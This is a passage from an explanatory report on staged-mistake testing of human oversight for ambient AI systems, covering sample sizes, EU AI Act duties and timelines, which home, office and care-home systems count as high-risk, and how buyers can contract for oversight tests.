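*n* = 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 246

About 250 independent observations are therefore enough. To get equally precise results for owners, bystanders and people with impairments, the tester needs about 250 for each group.

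It is usually better to test many people once than a few people many times, because someone who misses one staged mistake will probably miss others like it. If 25 people each experience ten staged mistakes, there are 250 results. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between one person's results, those 250 provide only as much information as about 68 independent results, and the margin of error grows from 5 percentage points to nearly 10. People who share a room can also alert each other, which makes their results less independent.

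A household or a small care home can't collect 250 observations, but it can still detect serious failures. If people noticed 60% of mistakes, they would have only a 1% chance of missing five independent ones in a row, so five misses are good evidence that something is wrong. Five successes are less reassuring, since people who noticed only 55% of mistakes would still catch five in a row about one time in 20.

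### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires some of the conditions that staged mistakes test, though it doesn't require the staged mistakes themselves. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on them too much, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must also tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

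Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk systems. The right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person believes harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The EU AI Act requires much less of systems outside the high-risk category. Under Article 50, makers must make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This covers a voice assistant, but probably not a sensor that silently adjusts the heating.

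In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, points out that the regulation did not postpone the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI.

| Date | What applies from then |
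|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, including most emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses listed in the Act, such as monitoring workers' performance |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

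The right to an explanation depends on the list of high-risk uses, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. The standards meant to show makers how to comply are also late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to that month's update of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

The high-risk rules also exempt systems already on the market, unless their design changes significantly or they are intended for public authorities. The exemption covers every unit of a model, including units sold later. A private care home could therefore install a new monitoring system in 2030 without these duties applying, if the same model had first gone on sale in 2027 and had not changed.

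### Which ambient systems the Act reaches

An ambient system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. To be high-risk because of the product, it must generally meet both of two conditions: the AI is a safety component or the product itself, and an outside body has to assess the product before sale. The 2026 amendments narrowed what counts as a safety component. A system has a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the regulation's introduction excludes systems intended solely for convenience, automation or better performance. However, a component also counts if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose.

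| System | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning thermostat in a home | No | Its purpose is comfort and saving energy |
| AI that shuts down a gas boiler after detecting a fault | Yes | It prevents harm, in a product that needs outside assessment |
| Camera that measures a patient's pulse and breathing | Yes | It is likely to be a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| Sensors that dim an office's lights | No | They don't evaluate anyone |
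| AI that uses sensors to judge whether staff do their jobs | Yes | Monitoring workers' performance is a listed use |
| Ambient scribe | It depends | Some count as medical devices and others only as documentation tools |

The thermostat is the least certain "no" in the table. Its maker may intend it only to save energy, but its failure in winter could endanger a frail occupant. It is still unclear how broadly authorities will interpret that part of the definition.

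People who use AI at home for personal purposes have no duties under the Act. For example, neither the Act nor data protection law requires a father who automates the heating to explain it to his family.

### What a compliant system can still lack

Even a high-risk system that meets every requirement may leave the people in the room unable to correct it. The Act assigns oversight to people chosen by the organisation, such as the nurse at the desk, without giving the resident in the bed or her visiting son any control. The nurse may have a working stop button but no way of knowing that the resident wants the system stopped.

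The Act also doesn't set a minimum for how often overseers must catch mistakes. A maker can provide clear instructions, a display and a stop button, and the staff may still correct only 168 mistakes out of 1,000. Training might improve that, but the 2026 amendments softened the general duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. Training can also leave gaps, as it did for the Swedish care worker who had been trained but didn't know whether the night cameras transmitted sound.

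The right to an explanation under Article 86 comes after a decision and covers only serious ones, so it wouldn't help a family whose lights went out at dinner. It also excludes systems that help to run critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. If a European utility locked its customers' thermostats, as Xcel did in Colorado, using AI that counted as part of the grid's safety equipment, Article 86 would not entitle the customers to know why.

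Buyers can ask for more than the law requires. A care provider or an office landlord could make the final payment depend on a staged test in the building three months after installation. The contract would name the mistakes to stage, the groups to test and the share of mistakes that each group must notice and permanently correct. A supplier that has only counted overrides will have trouble promising what share visitors will notice and correct.
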